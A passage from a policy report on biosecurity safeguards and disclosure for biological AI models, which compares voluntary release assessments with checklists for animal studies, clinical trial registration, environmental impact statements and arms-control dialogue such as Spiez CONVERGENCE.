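Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale explained the procedure to the National Academies workshop. Staff first test a model on a fixed set of tasks in areas of concern, including viral proteins. Examples of these tasks are predicting protein structures and the effects of mutations. Staff use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They also measure how much a safeguard, such as leaving out some training data, would reduce the risk.

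Outside experts then judge whether the model makes harm more likely or easier to cause, and whether the benefits to science and public health outweigh that risk. If the model needs safeguards, the company chooses from a list: filtering sequences, releasing the model in stages, admitting only vetted partners, or offering an application programming interface (API), through which users send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers.

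EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 through an API and let people download only a small version. It left millions of viral sequences out of the small version's training data and filtered out keywords related to pathogens. The model remained useful for most purposes but became worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a mutated virus will survive and reproduce. Sofroniew acknowledged that many scientists use such models to study viruses and develop vaccines, and that the decision "reduces the scientific value of the tool for those people". He said the company would keep considering whether to include viral sequences in future models.

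This was a substantive change with a known drawback, which most impact statements lack. Its effect may not last, though. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe the case of Evo 2, whose developers had also left out many viruses. Some of the same researchers trained the model further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting both viral sequences it had not seen and which coronavirus variants escape immunity.

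Retraining a model takes skill, but perhaps less than it used to. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, warns that AI agents may help users restore capabilities that developers removed. A developer who leaves data out of training as a safeguard should therefore test how easily somebody could restore the missing capability, and report the result.

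### What later releases disclosed

Even well-funded organisations have found it hard to know what to assess. Girish Patangay told the workshop that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative had struggled to find guidance on when to release its biological models. "We're new to this space," he said. Outside experts helped the organisation build its own risk-management framework for all biological foundation models, the large models that other researchers adapt to many tasks. He described the framework's aims but not its tests or thresholds.

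Biohub has the same founders, Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, and it recruited the EvolutionaryScale team, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models* (2026). Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* includes a fairly specific safety statement for the 2026 release. A safety team assessed each component, compared it with existing open models, and tested how much it would help with particular tasks relevant to misuse. The preprint's appendix gives details of those tests.

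Biohub then released the weights of its main models (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download and modify. Its website blocks keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins, though researchers can ask for wider access. But anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter, so the filter stops only people who can't or won't run the model themselves. Such limited protection may be reasonable if the tests found that the models add little to what was already freely available, so the appendix matters more than the filter.

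Some academic teams also give reasons for an open release. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viral genomes. Its developers judged the risk to be low because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans and only four are on a US list of possible bioterrorism agents. Readers can check these figures, but the figures describe only the training data, and the developers could have learned more by testing what the model can do.

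The developers of AlphaFold 3 say they consulted more than 50 experts before its release in 2024. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) includes this example in a collection of between 10 and 20 statements and practices meant to help other developers write their own. Consulting experts is a good sign, but readers cannot tell whether it changed anything unless they can see what the experts concluded.

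### The 2024 commitments

In March 2024, more than 100 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed voluntary commitments. They included Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in chemistry. The previous October, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington had held a summit modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where geneticists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

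Signatories promised to review the safety and security of new models before release, report on their research practices, and support checks on orders for synthetic DNA. GeekWire (2024) reported that the organisers did not intend to enforce these promises, and that a signature did not commit the signer's employer. No researchers from Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, were among the early signatories. Ian Haydon of the Institute called implementation "the next and most important step".

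By June 2024 the commitments had more than 160 signatories, including the ESM3 team, according to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3*. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) point out that the commitments did not define dangerous capabilities, and that nobody had yet discussed standards for testing them. Two of them had signed the commitments. More than a year after the launch, the group knew of no published outside assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

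ESM3 is evidence that some signatories kept their promise. Nobody appears to have checked whether each of the others did, so the best available evidence is a count of what developers in general have done.

### How many models have safeguards

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024. The researchers searched three databases of papers, found about 34,000 results, and used language models to select the relevant papers and extract information from them. They checked by hand every model that appeared to have a safeguard, as well as 72 prominent models.

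They counted only concrete actions, such as removing dangerous data, restricting access or blocking harmful outputs. They did not count acknowledgments that somebody could misuse the model or claims that its benefits outweighed its risks.

Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, and just over half of those were frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose chatbots. Among the frontier models, 95% had one, compared with 1.4% of the specialised models. The published percentages imply that, of about 1,174 specialised models, about 17 had a documented safeguard, about 12 had a documented risk assessment, and about nine had been tested for dangerous capabilities. Evo 2 was one of the few with both an assessment and tests.

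*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported a similar share in an earlier count of more than 360 models. The two figures do not show a trend, because the earlier count prioritized leading models and the later one includes many obscure ones. Still, neither suggests that the 2024 commitments spread far beyond a few developers.

The newer figure could be somewhat too low. Epoch AI's researchers did not manually check most of the models that seemed to have no safeguards, and they would have missed any safeguard described only on a website. They would also have missed models with no paper, and they say they know little about what drug companies build for internal use. Models for designing proteins or small molecules make up almost half of the database, but the researchers do not report safeguards for drug-design models separately.

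Most of these models could do little harm, so a missing safeguard is not always a failure. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 leading tools mentioned earlier as red, meaning high concern, and 15 as amber, meaning they needed a closer look. The other 29, about half of even the most advanced tools, were in neither group. The missing assessments are more worrying than the missing safeguards, because without an assessment nobody knows which group a new model belongs in.

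### What a release statement should measure

Pannu and colleagues list capabilities to test AI models for. They started from the experimental results that US policy on dual-use research already treated as dangerous, and worked out what a model would have to do to help produce each one. The list includes making a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, infect new hosts, resist treatment, or escape immunity or detection. It also includes designing toxic molecules and making a pathogen or toxin more stable in the environment.

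They think that by 2025 scientists had fully demonstrated only one of these AI capabilities, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. They would test first for anything that could help start a pandemic. But for a drug-discovery company, toxicity may be the most relevant item on the list.

They prefer capabilities to a list of named pathogens because a list can miss new threats and give developers false confidence. The tests must also suit the model. Evaluators can ask a chatbot questions about weapons, but a protein model needs a computational task, such as ranking mutations by their effects. Evo 2's developers adapted an existing benchmark for this.

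When developers compare a new model with free alternatives, they should include older tools that don't use AI. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that such tools can still match AI models on some tasks, including predicting certain properties of viruses.

Like Hanke and colleagues, Pannu and colleagues want developers to decide, before testing a model, which results would be unacceptable and how they would respond. The release statement could then report whether the model passed.

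Confirming a dangerous prediction in a laboratory could cause an accident, so evaluators have to rely on safer substitutes, which may not predict the real danger well. Some companies also keep the contents of their tests secret to avoid creating an information hazard. Pannu and colleagues suggest that governments build a secure channel for developers to share tests with one another and with officials.

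Small teams will need simpler help. RAND plans an online calculator that will estimate a model's risk and suggest safeguards, based on the model characteristics and release plans that developers enter. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate, which is sensible because it will rely on the developers' own answers.

### What the results could trigger

A bad test result should change how the developer releases the model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four risk levels. Developers would release a model fully and openly only at the lowest level, where it has very little capability relevant to misuse. At the other three levels, users would have to show they are legitimate, and the checks would become stricter as the risk rises.

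What people can do with a model also depends on which parts the developer releases. The code alone lets other scientists examine the method, but they need the training data and enough computing power to recreate the model. With the code and weights, they can run the model immediately, remove its safeguards and pass it on. An API gives them only the model's outputs, and the developer can monitor requests. Carter and Butchello would therefore allow lighter identity checks for an API than for a download, which would also make it easier for researchers at less well-known institutions to use a risky model.

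Google DeepMind already restricts access to AlphaFold 3 in a similar way. Anybody can use a version of it online, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that tiered access would work well for a biological design system, because people either have access to it or they don't. "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control," he told the workshop. This is a strong objection to sharing weights with vetted users, any of whom could leak them, but a weaker one to offering an API, which the developer can switch off. An API for a toxicity model would still return toxicity scores, so someone would have to watch for users who repeatedly search for the most poisonous molecules. CEPI, the vaccine funder, is building an AI system to prepare for pandemics and treats managed access as one layer of its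 security, along with data security and possibly an AI agent that watches for misuse.

Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict some of the data before anyone trains a model on it. Their proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which Hanke and colleagues use to trigger review, work as follows.

| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | Data that teach a model what viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms generally look like | Managed access, with records of use |
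| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would run their code in a secure research environment instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay there. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way, though seldom to train large AI models.

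The controls would apply only to new data, so they could not stop anyone from using viral sequences already public. They would also lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when scientists need to share data quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that experimental data on what viruses do will matter most for dangerous capabilities, but they acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, restricting experimental data will be less effective. The levels also do not cover toxic chemicals.

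### Voluntary assessment and the law

*AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science*, called the protein designers' commitments "a crucial first step". Its authors, three of whom had worked on the original Evo model, wanted governments to go further and make rules for advanced biological models, Axios reported in *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024).

One argument for compulsory rules is that a developer who restricts a model loses users and credit, while academic norms reward open release. Another is that a single careless release can undo everyone else's caution, since an attacker needs only one suitable model. Bloomfield and colleagues add that scientists and their funders are not objective enough to regulate themselves entirely. They want an independent board to classify pathogen data under rules that bind private companies as well as grant holders, with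 deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

A rule can be compulsory and still apply to very few models. This matters because many scientists worry that such rules would burden thousands of harmless projects, most of them at universities with no compliance staff. Pannu and colleagues want governments to use "a scalpel rather than an ax", and a participant in the National Academies workshop said that the strongest measures should be kept for the most serious threats. This seems feasible, since the RAND review gave few red ratings. A sensible rule would require a short assessment of every model in a few risky categories, and outside testing only of those that seem dangerous.

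Those models are hard to find without relying on their developers' candour. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended scrutiny of models with capabilities of concern "as based on developer claims". This criterion is easy to apply because developers like to advertise what their models can do, but a company could avoid scrutiny by advertising less.

Lawmakers have mostly used size as the criterion instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, effective 1 January 2027, for large frontier developers. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs for specialised biological models used about 10^24 calculations, about a hundredth of California's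 threshold. A large drug company would easily meet the revenue test, but these laws would not cover it unless it trained a model on the scale of the leading chatbots. A specialised drug-discovery start-up would almost certainly meet neither test.

The laws may still affect drug-discovery firms indirectly by covering the developers of the general-purpose models that these firms use to plan experiments or run design software. But the laws do not require these firms to assess their own models or publish anything about the models' potential for misuse.

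A 2023 federal executive order set a lower threshold for biology, requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 calculations. ESM3 and Evo 2 both exceeded that threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In Europe, the AI Act exempts models used exclusively for scientific research.

Restoring the lower threshold would cover a few of the largest biological models, but size may not be a good predictor of their danger. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls it an open question how well computing power predicts a biological tool's risk. Epoch AI's researchers think progress in the field depends more on data than on computing power. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research would not have covered the toxic-molecule experiment, which ran on a computer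 the company already owned.

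## What disclosure requirements have done in other fields

None of the studies of AI impact statements followed a control group of researchers who did not have to write one. Medical research has required other kinds of disclosure for years, and researchers have tested some of these requirements more rigorously, in one case with a randomised trial. The medical rules are about honest reporting, not misuse, but they raise the same question of whether required disclosure changes how researchers work.

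### Two checklists for animal studies

Scientists who test treatments on animals tend to find larger effects if they choose which animals get the treatment, or know which ones got it when they judge the results. They can avoid this bias by assigning animals at random and judging results "blind". They should also calculate in advance how many animals they need, and report any they left out of the analysis. Many papers mention none of these steps. In 2010 a British working group published the ARRIVE guidelines on what such papers should report. Many journals endorsed them, with little effect.

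In 2015 the journal *PLOS ONE* tested a stronger requirement, described in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019). The journal randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research into two groups. It handled one group as usual and told authors in the other that their manuscript could not advance until they had completed an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they dealt with each item. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper came from, scored each accepted paper on 38 items, and a third settled disagreements.

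No paper in either group met all 38 items. The median paper in the checklist group met 39.5% of the relevant items, compared with 36.8% in the other group. Only one item improved significantly. The share of papers describing the animals' living conditions, such as food, light and temperature, rose from 52% to 74%. This is probably one of the easiest items to add to a finished paper, because researchers can look up the details, which seldom cast doubt on the results. The share of papers that reported whether anyone had judged the results blind barely changed, from 18.8% to 19.2%.

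If authors did not submit a checklist, the journal reminded them once and then let the manuscript proceed without one. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Even so, 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group (91%) came with a completed checklist. These papers were almost the same as the others, but they spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

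The Nature journals had introduced their own checklist in May 2013. Life-science authors had to complete it when revising a paper and state whether they had taken steps such as blinding. In *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), Malcolm Macleod, who also worked on the *PLOS ONE* trial, and many collaborators compared papers submitted before and after the change. They matched these with papers on similar topics in other journals, and again the assessors did not know which were which.

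In the Nature journals, the number of animal studies that addressed all four steps rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16%). In the other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after. But a paper counted as addressing a step even if it only stated that the researchers had not taken it.

| Step | Reported taking it, before | After | Of the rest, mentioned it, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
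| Random assignment, with the method | 2% | 11% | 8% | 64% |
| Blinding | 4% | 23% | 2% | 55% |
| Calculating the number of animals | 2% | 15% | 2% | 58% |

Authors mostly complied by admitting that they had not taken the step. Macleod and colleagues consider this an improvement, because readers can judge the results accordingly, but they acknowledge that experimental design improved much less than reporting. Even the rise in blinding from 4% to 23% may overstate the change in conduct. Authors submitted all the later papers within 18 months of the new policy, and many of the experiments must already have been finished or under way when it began. Some authors had probably blinded their experiments anyway and would not have mentioned it before the policy.

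### Why the two results differ

The much harder target in the *PLOS ONE* trial, 38 items instead of four, does not explain the difference. Hair and colleagues also counted the papers that reported the same four steps, which were 1.5% of those without the checklist and 0.9% of those with it.

Enforcement is a better explanation. Editors at the Nature journals were closely involved and asked for the checklist during revision, when authors are close to publication and will do most of what an editor wants. *PLOS ONE* asked at submission and did not enforce the request. The Nature checklist was also shorter, with 10 items compared with ARRIVE's 20, many with several parts.

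The *Nature* result is also less certain, because the study was not randomised. The journals' editors and reviewers probably paid more attention to reporting after 2013, and that may have helped as much as the form did. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (Han, Olonisakin and colleagues, 2017) found better reporting in *Nature* using *Cell* as a comparison, but it was not randomised either. If editors' attention was the cause, a journal that copied only the form would see little improvement, as happened at *PLOS ONE*.

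Other studies suggest that checking matters. Hair and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial at a medical journal, in which using reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final papers. Macleod and colleagues cite a small study of checklists for clinical trials, in which authors' answers matched the published paper in only one case out of six. Instructions alone seem to have very little effect. After an audit criticised the *Journal of Neurophysiology* in 2016, its publisher added requirements to its guidance for authors. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* describes a second audit, of 580 papers from 2019 and 2020, in which several practices were no better or had got worse.

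Checking takes a lot of work, though. *PLOS ONE* was receiving about 44,000 submissions a year, but Macleod and colleagues needed 17 months to score fewer than 900 papers. Their trained assessors often disagreed about whether a paper met an item.

### Clinical trial registration

Animal researchers filled in both checklists after doing their experiments. Organisations running clinical trials register them much earlier, publicly recording that a trial exists and what it will measure, so they can't easily hide a bad result or change the question afterwards.

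A 2007 US law requires public disclosure of many drug and medical device trials. The organisation responsible must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The law excludes the earliest-stage drug trials, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that it does not cover most of the more than 500,000 studies on the official registry.

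*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials from before and after the law, all used to support Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies had registered 64% of the 101 earlier trials and posted results for 10%. They did both for all 41 later trials. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, ten never appeared in a journal and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. All six later trials without a positive result were published, one with a misleading interpretation.

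This was a change in conduct, not only in paperwork, because hiding a bad result is itself the harm the law was meant to prevent. However, six trials are very few, and there was no control group. The companies also all wanted drug approvals from the FDA, which enforces the law. That probably did more to make them comply than the threat of a fine, since the approvals studied ended in 2014 and, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the FDA could fine offenders only after new rules in 2016.

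Reporting is much less complete where the law does not require it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of the universities' trials that were due to report had no results on the same US registry. The US law applied to only four of the trials. The law may not explain the whole gap, because results from some of the other trials may have appeared in journals, and universities usually have fewer staff for this work than drug companies do.

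Companies covered by the law don't always report on time or accurately either. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. On average, results took longer than the one-year limit to appear, though a few very late studies can raise an average a lot. Talebi, Redberg and Ross's *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (2020) compared registry and journal results for large late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and 2017, and found at least one difference in 74% of them.

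Enforcement is still light. In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies that had failed to report results (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). The agency does not publicly track who is late, so a group at the University of Oxford does, on the website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. The registry is public, so Talebi and colleagues and the Oxford group could both check on companies without asking permission.

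### Environmental impact statements

The name "impact statement" comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it builds, funds or permits a project likely to do significant environmental harm. The agency announces its plan, publishes a draft, takes public comments, and issues a final statement, followed by a decision. It must consider alternatives, but it may choose the most harmful one if it has properly studied the consequences.

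Environmental impact statements take far longer to write than anything a journal or conference requires. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for those completed in 2024, 28% less than in 2020. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023, but agencies had met it for only 39% of statements since then, according to official figures cited by C3 News Mag, an advocacy newsletter. Only about 1% of federal environmental reviews are full statements. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, argues that reviews are seldom the main reason a project is late.

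It is much harder to find out whether the statements have changed projects. The council's reports measure time, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of how many projects agencies changed because of what they learned. Comparing the draft with the final decision would miss a lot, because an agency may drop a bad idea before writing the draft, or add enough protection that the project no longer needs a full statement. In both cases the law would have worked but left little evidence. Agencies also revise plans because of cost or politics, and a researcher could easily credit those changes to the statement.

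Public comment and lawsuits are the main checks on quality. Local people can point out a wetland that the agency overlooked, and the agency has to respond to substantive comments. If it ignores something important, opponents can sue, and a judge can order it to redo the work. This gives agencies good reason to be thorough, but also to write defensively. The R Street Institute (2021), another think tank, reports that the median statement reached 490 pages in 2016 before falling to 312 in 2019. It also found that agencies tended to win more often in court when they had spent longer on their documents, and that the Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to be sued. This is only a correlation, and the Forest Service may simply manage more disputed land. But if length does help in court, some of those pages do more to protect the agency from lawsuits than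 to protect the environment.

The courts' role is now shrinking. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what a statement should cover. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (CBS News, 2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. The act gives opponents of energy projects 150 days to sue, according to *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (Inquisitr, 2026). While the bill was before the Senate, supporters said that long reviews delayed energy and infrastructure projects. Critics warned that shorter reviews and narrower access to courts could reduce scrutiny of environmental harm, Jones (2026) reports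 in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*.

Nobody can know yet who is right. Comparing the thoroughness of statements written before and after the change may help researchers find out how much the threat of a lawsuit mattered.

### When disclosure changes conduct

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, and only the *PLOS ONE* trial was randomised. Still, researchers and agencies seem to take disclosure more seriously when someone can find out that an answer is wrong. *PLOS ONE* authors had little reason to expect that. At the Nature journals, an editor could check authors' answers. The FDA could check those of drug companies, and opponents could challenge federal agencies in court. One team in Stanford's ethics review similarly said it had looked harder for harms because a panel would read its statement.

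Penalties seem to work best when the person who has to disclose is waiting for a decision. An editor can withhold a paper, the FDA can withhold approval, and a funder can withhold a grant, all without starting a separate legal process. But strong penalties can also lead to very long documents, as they have in environmental law, and a research team afraid of losing its grant might hire someone to write a statement that nobody can fault.

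A disclosure question asked after an experiment can't change how the experiment was run. An animal researcher, for example, can't go back and assign the animals at random. Hair and colleagues mention evidence that the quality of reporting in papers resembles that in the plans scientists submitted for approval beforehand, so even a question asked when the paper is submitted may come too late. At ICLR, too, authors who resubmitted flagged papers mostly changed only the wording or nothing at all.

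Disclosure questions also have to be about the research itself. "Did you judge the results blind?" has a factual answer, and even a "no" is informative. NeurIPS asks whether authors discussed negative impacts, a requirement they can meet by adding a paragraph. For a toxicity model, a more useful question would be whether the team had measured how much better its model finds very poisonous compounds than free models do. If the Nature journals are a guide, most teams would at first answer "no". A reviewer could then ask for the test, and a funder could require it next time.

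### Limits of the comparison

Disclosing a shortcoming in an animal study helps readers because they know to trust the result less. Disclosing that developers skipped a safety test on a dangerous model protects no one unless somebody acts on it before release, because the disclosure won't deter a person looking for a poison. With clinical trials, by contrast, posting the results achieves most of the law's purpose.

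Misuse is also too rare and too well hidden to count. Assessors could read 672 papers and see whether each one mentioned blinding, but nobody can count the attacks that a dual-use impact statement prevented. Researchers would have to measure earlier steps instead, such as whether teams tested their models, removed dangerous data or restricted access, and assume that these safeguards work.

Outsiders can compare a clinical trial's registration with its published results, which has been the most useful check on trials. Keeping dangerous AI capabilities secret removes this check, but listing them in a public registry would be an information hazard.

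A dual-use statement would also lack the opponents whose scrutiny keeps environmental statements accurate. People who live beside a planned pipeline know it may harm them, so they read the draft, complain and sometimes sue. But nobody knows in advance who might be poisoned with the help of a drug-discovery model.

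## Dialogue between industry, academia and government

Arms-control officials and biosecurity specialists could supply the scrutiny that future victims cannot, provided they meet the people who build the software.

An impact statement can include only what its author already knows. In a conversation, a weapons specialist can tell a chemist about a threat the chemist has never considered, and the chemist can explain which feared uses are technically possible. They can also try to agree on thresholds, such as how well a model must predict severe toxicity before its developers restrict access. A researcher writing an impact statement alone can only guess where others would set those thresholds.

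### Spiez CONVERGENCE

Spiez Laboratory runs its conference series with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, the organisers explain that speakers come from universities, start-ups and multinational companies, and that the audience includes officials who work on controlling chemical and biological weapons. They choose topics and speakers by how much the research could affect the treaties that ban those weapons. Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026) also lists export controls among the subjects discussed. Participation is by invitation only, but the laboratory publishes the conference reports (Spiez Laboratory, 2024).

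Invitations can reach researchers who would never have asked for advice because they didn't suspect that their work could be misused, as was the case for the team at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. The organisers found the company because they were looking for technology relevant to the treaties rather than for scientists who were already worried.

The organisers report that speakers often start thinking about misuse before they arrive, because they know somebody will ask what harm their research could do. The invitation alone led the company to run the toxic-molecule experiment, which it presented at Spiez in 2021. Years of work on toxicity had not led the company to consider misuse, so this is good evidence that a question from outsiders can change what a company thinks about, but it is a single, famous case. The organisers write that many participants have rethought their research, but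 they don't say how many or what those participants did differently. The experiment also later brought Ekins inquiries from people with malicious purposes.

Meetings can calm fears as well as raise them. When 3D printing was new, participants worried that it would let people get around export controls by making weapons equipment themselves. The organisers later revisited the subject and concluded that the technology had not developed as feared.

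DNA synthesis has come up repeatedly. In 2020, Swiss researchers built a working copy of the coronavirus from its genetic sequence within 33 days of the sequence's publication. The organisers point out that this ability helps an attacker only if building a pathogen is easier than finding a natural sample, or if the attacker wants to alter the pathogen. Officials can use a test like this to decide which advances need attention.

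### What reaches the weapons treaties

Governments have no duty to act on what they hear at Spiez. The chemical weapons treaty does give scientific advice a formal route, through a scientific advisory board at the OPCW. The OPCW's director-general at the time, Fernando Arias, also opened the 2022 Spiez conference, according to Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2024).

The OPCW also helped an international group of chemists write the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015. These are voluntary principles on matters such as education, safety, oversight and accountability, and they inspired the code of conduct that Ekins and his colleagues later proposed. These general principles had existed for about five years, but the company did not think about misuse until it received the invitation from Spiez, which raised a specific question.

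According to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, OPCW staff organised or joined several expert meetings on AI in 2024, ending with a global conference in Rabat that the OPCW hosted with Morocco in October. The most recent result is the scientific advisers' 2026 report, in which they warn that AI tools for planning chemical syntheses could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. The advisers can only advise, and member states have had trouble reaching agreement. At their 2023 review conference, they could not agree on a final document, according to GCSP's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

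Members of the biological weapons treaty did agree on a final document at their 2022 review conference, but the treaty has no effective process for reviewing science. None of the many proposals for one has won every member's support, so individual governments have to raise new developments themselves. A working group on strengthening the treaty was still discussing the matter in August 2024, when it scheduled one day out of five for science and technology (CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024)). There is therefore no obvious official body to receive a warning about AI-designed pathogens, although there is one for AI-designed poisons.

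NTI has set up the AIxBio Global Forum, which operates outside the treaties, where experts and policymakers from different countries can work together on AI and biology. In July 2025, the forum helped produce NTI's *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, a statement whose signatories warn that AI could help people evade disease surveillance, medical treatments and the screening of DNA orders. They add that weaker defences could make biological weapons seem more useful to an attacker.

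The statement's signatories called on governments, industry, academia, philanthropists and civil society to develop rules and technical safeguards together. They signed as individuals, and NTI (2025) notes that listing their affiliations does not imply that their institutions endorse the statement. The statement is not binding, but it is a useful record of what a group of experts worries about.

### The 2025 National Academies workshop

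The workshop on sharing in silico research, which supplied many of the views in earlier sections, ran over two afternoons in April 2025. Valda Vinson of *Science* and Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the planning committee. The National Academies agenda lists speakers from journals, preprint servers, two national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, biotechnology companies, a defence contractor, a research funder and several universities. Ekins spoke on the second day. Audience members could submit ideas online and vote for the ones they liked.

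London asked participants to concentrate on how scientists share research rather than how they conduct it. Sharing included papers, code, datasets, model weights, blogs and social media. He wanted to know what criteria people should use to weigh benefits against risks, and how they could reduce the risks while keeping science open.

Most of the opening speakers at the National Academies workshop wanted to keep science open and look harder at a few risky cases. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology, who co-chaired the National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, suggested an if-then approach, in which scientists would decide what to publish based on what a design is meant to do and how easily someone could make it in a laboratory. The participants made no formal agreement, because the National Academies does not ask workshops to reach a consensus.

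The speakers differed over where the danger begins. Stuart saw a design on a computer as a hypothesis that people need to worry about as a biological agent only when somebody makes it. She thought the benefits currently outweighed the risks. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory was more worried and warned that "powerful biological designs and threats may not come from nature, but from code." She wanted a well-funded global framework modelled on the controls for nuclear technology.

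Gigi Gronvall doubted that anyone could write a general threshold, because it is nearly impossible to predict how a design will perform in the laboratory or what an attacker would do with it. This is why institutions have mostly judged research case by case.

Feilim Mac Gabhann of *PLOS Computational Biology* said that 98% of published computational studies share their code, and he credited this openness with helping research progress. But Del Valle considered it a risk, because most journals require authors to release models or code that somebody could misuse. Stuart doubted that withholding some of the data would stop a determined attacker.

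The workshop was unlikely to produce a rule, because its participants had no authority to make one and London presented it partly as a response to interest in voluntary guidance. He traced that interest in part to the US policy of May 2024. A month after the workshop, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy, so anyone who had hoped to turn the discussion into guidance under it could no longer do so.

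An earlier National Academies project had more effect. After the 2001 anthrax letters, a committee identified seven kinds of experiment that could make biological weapons easier to develop. Gronvall told the workshop that the committee's report led the government to establish the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which later reviewed the bird-flu papers. The committee had two advantages over the 2025 workshop. Its task was to agree on recommendations, and it reported soon after an attack, when officials wanted advice.

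### What 130 experts said

*Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) collected opinions on a larger scale, through interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with 130 people from industry, government, universities and policy organisations. The last column of this table combines industry and government, and its figures are calculated from the other columns.

| View | All (130) | Policy (17) | Academia (41) | Industry and government (72) |
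|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse in biology is urgent | 76% | 94% | 83% | about 68% |
| Governance standards should be clearer | 74% | 94% | 85% | about 63% |
| Current DNA screening tools are inadequate | 47% | 82% | 59% | about 32% |

The groups differed most over screening. Only about a third of industry and government interviewees doubted the screening tools. Some of them sell DNA, build the tools or investigate suspicious orders, so they may understand the tools better than the other interviewees do, or they may have a stake in defending them.

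Zhang and colleagues overstate how many of the people who thought misuse was urgent also found screening tools inadequate. They report 91.8%, but their own counts give only 57% of roughly 99 people. The 91.8% is actually the share of people who doubted the tools who also thought misuse was urgent (56 of 61).

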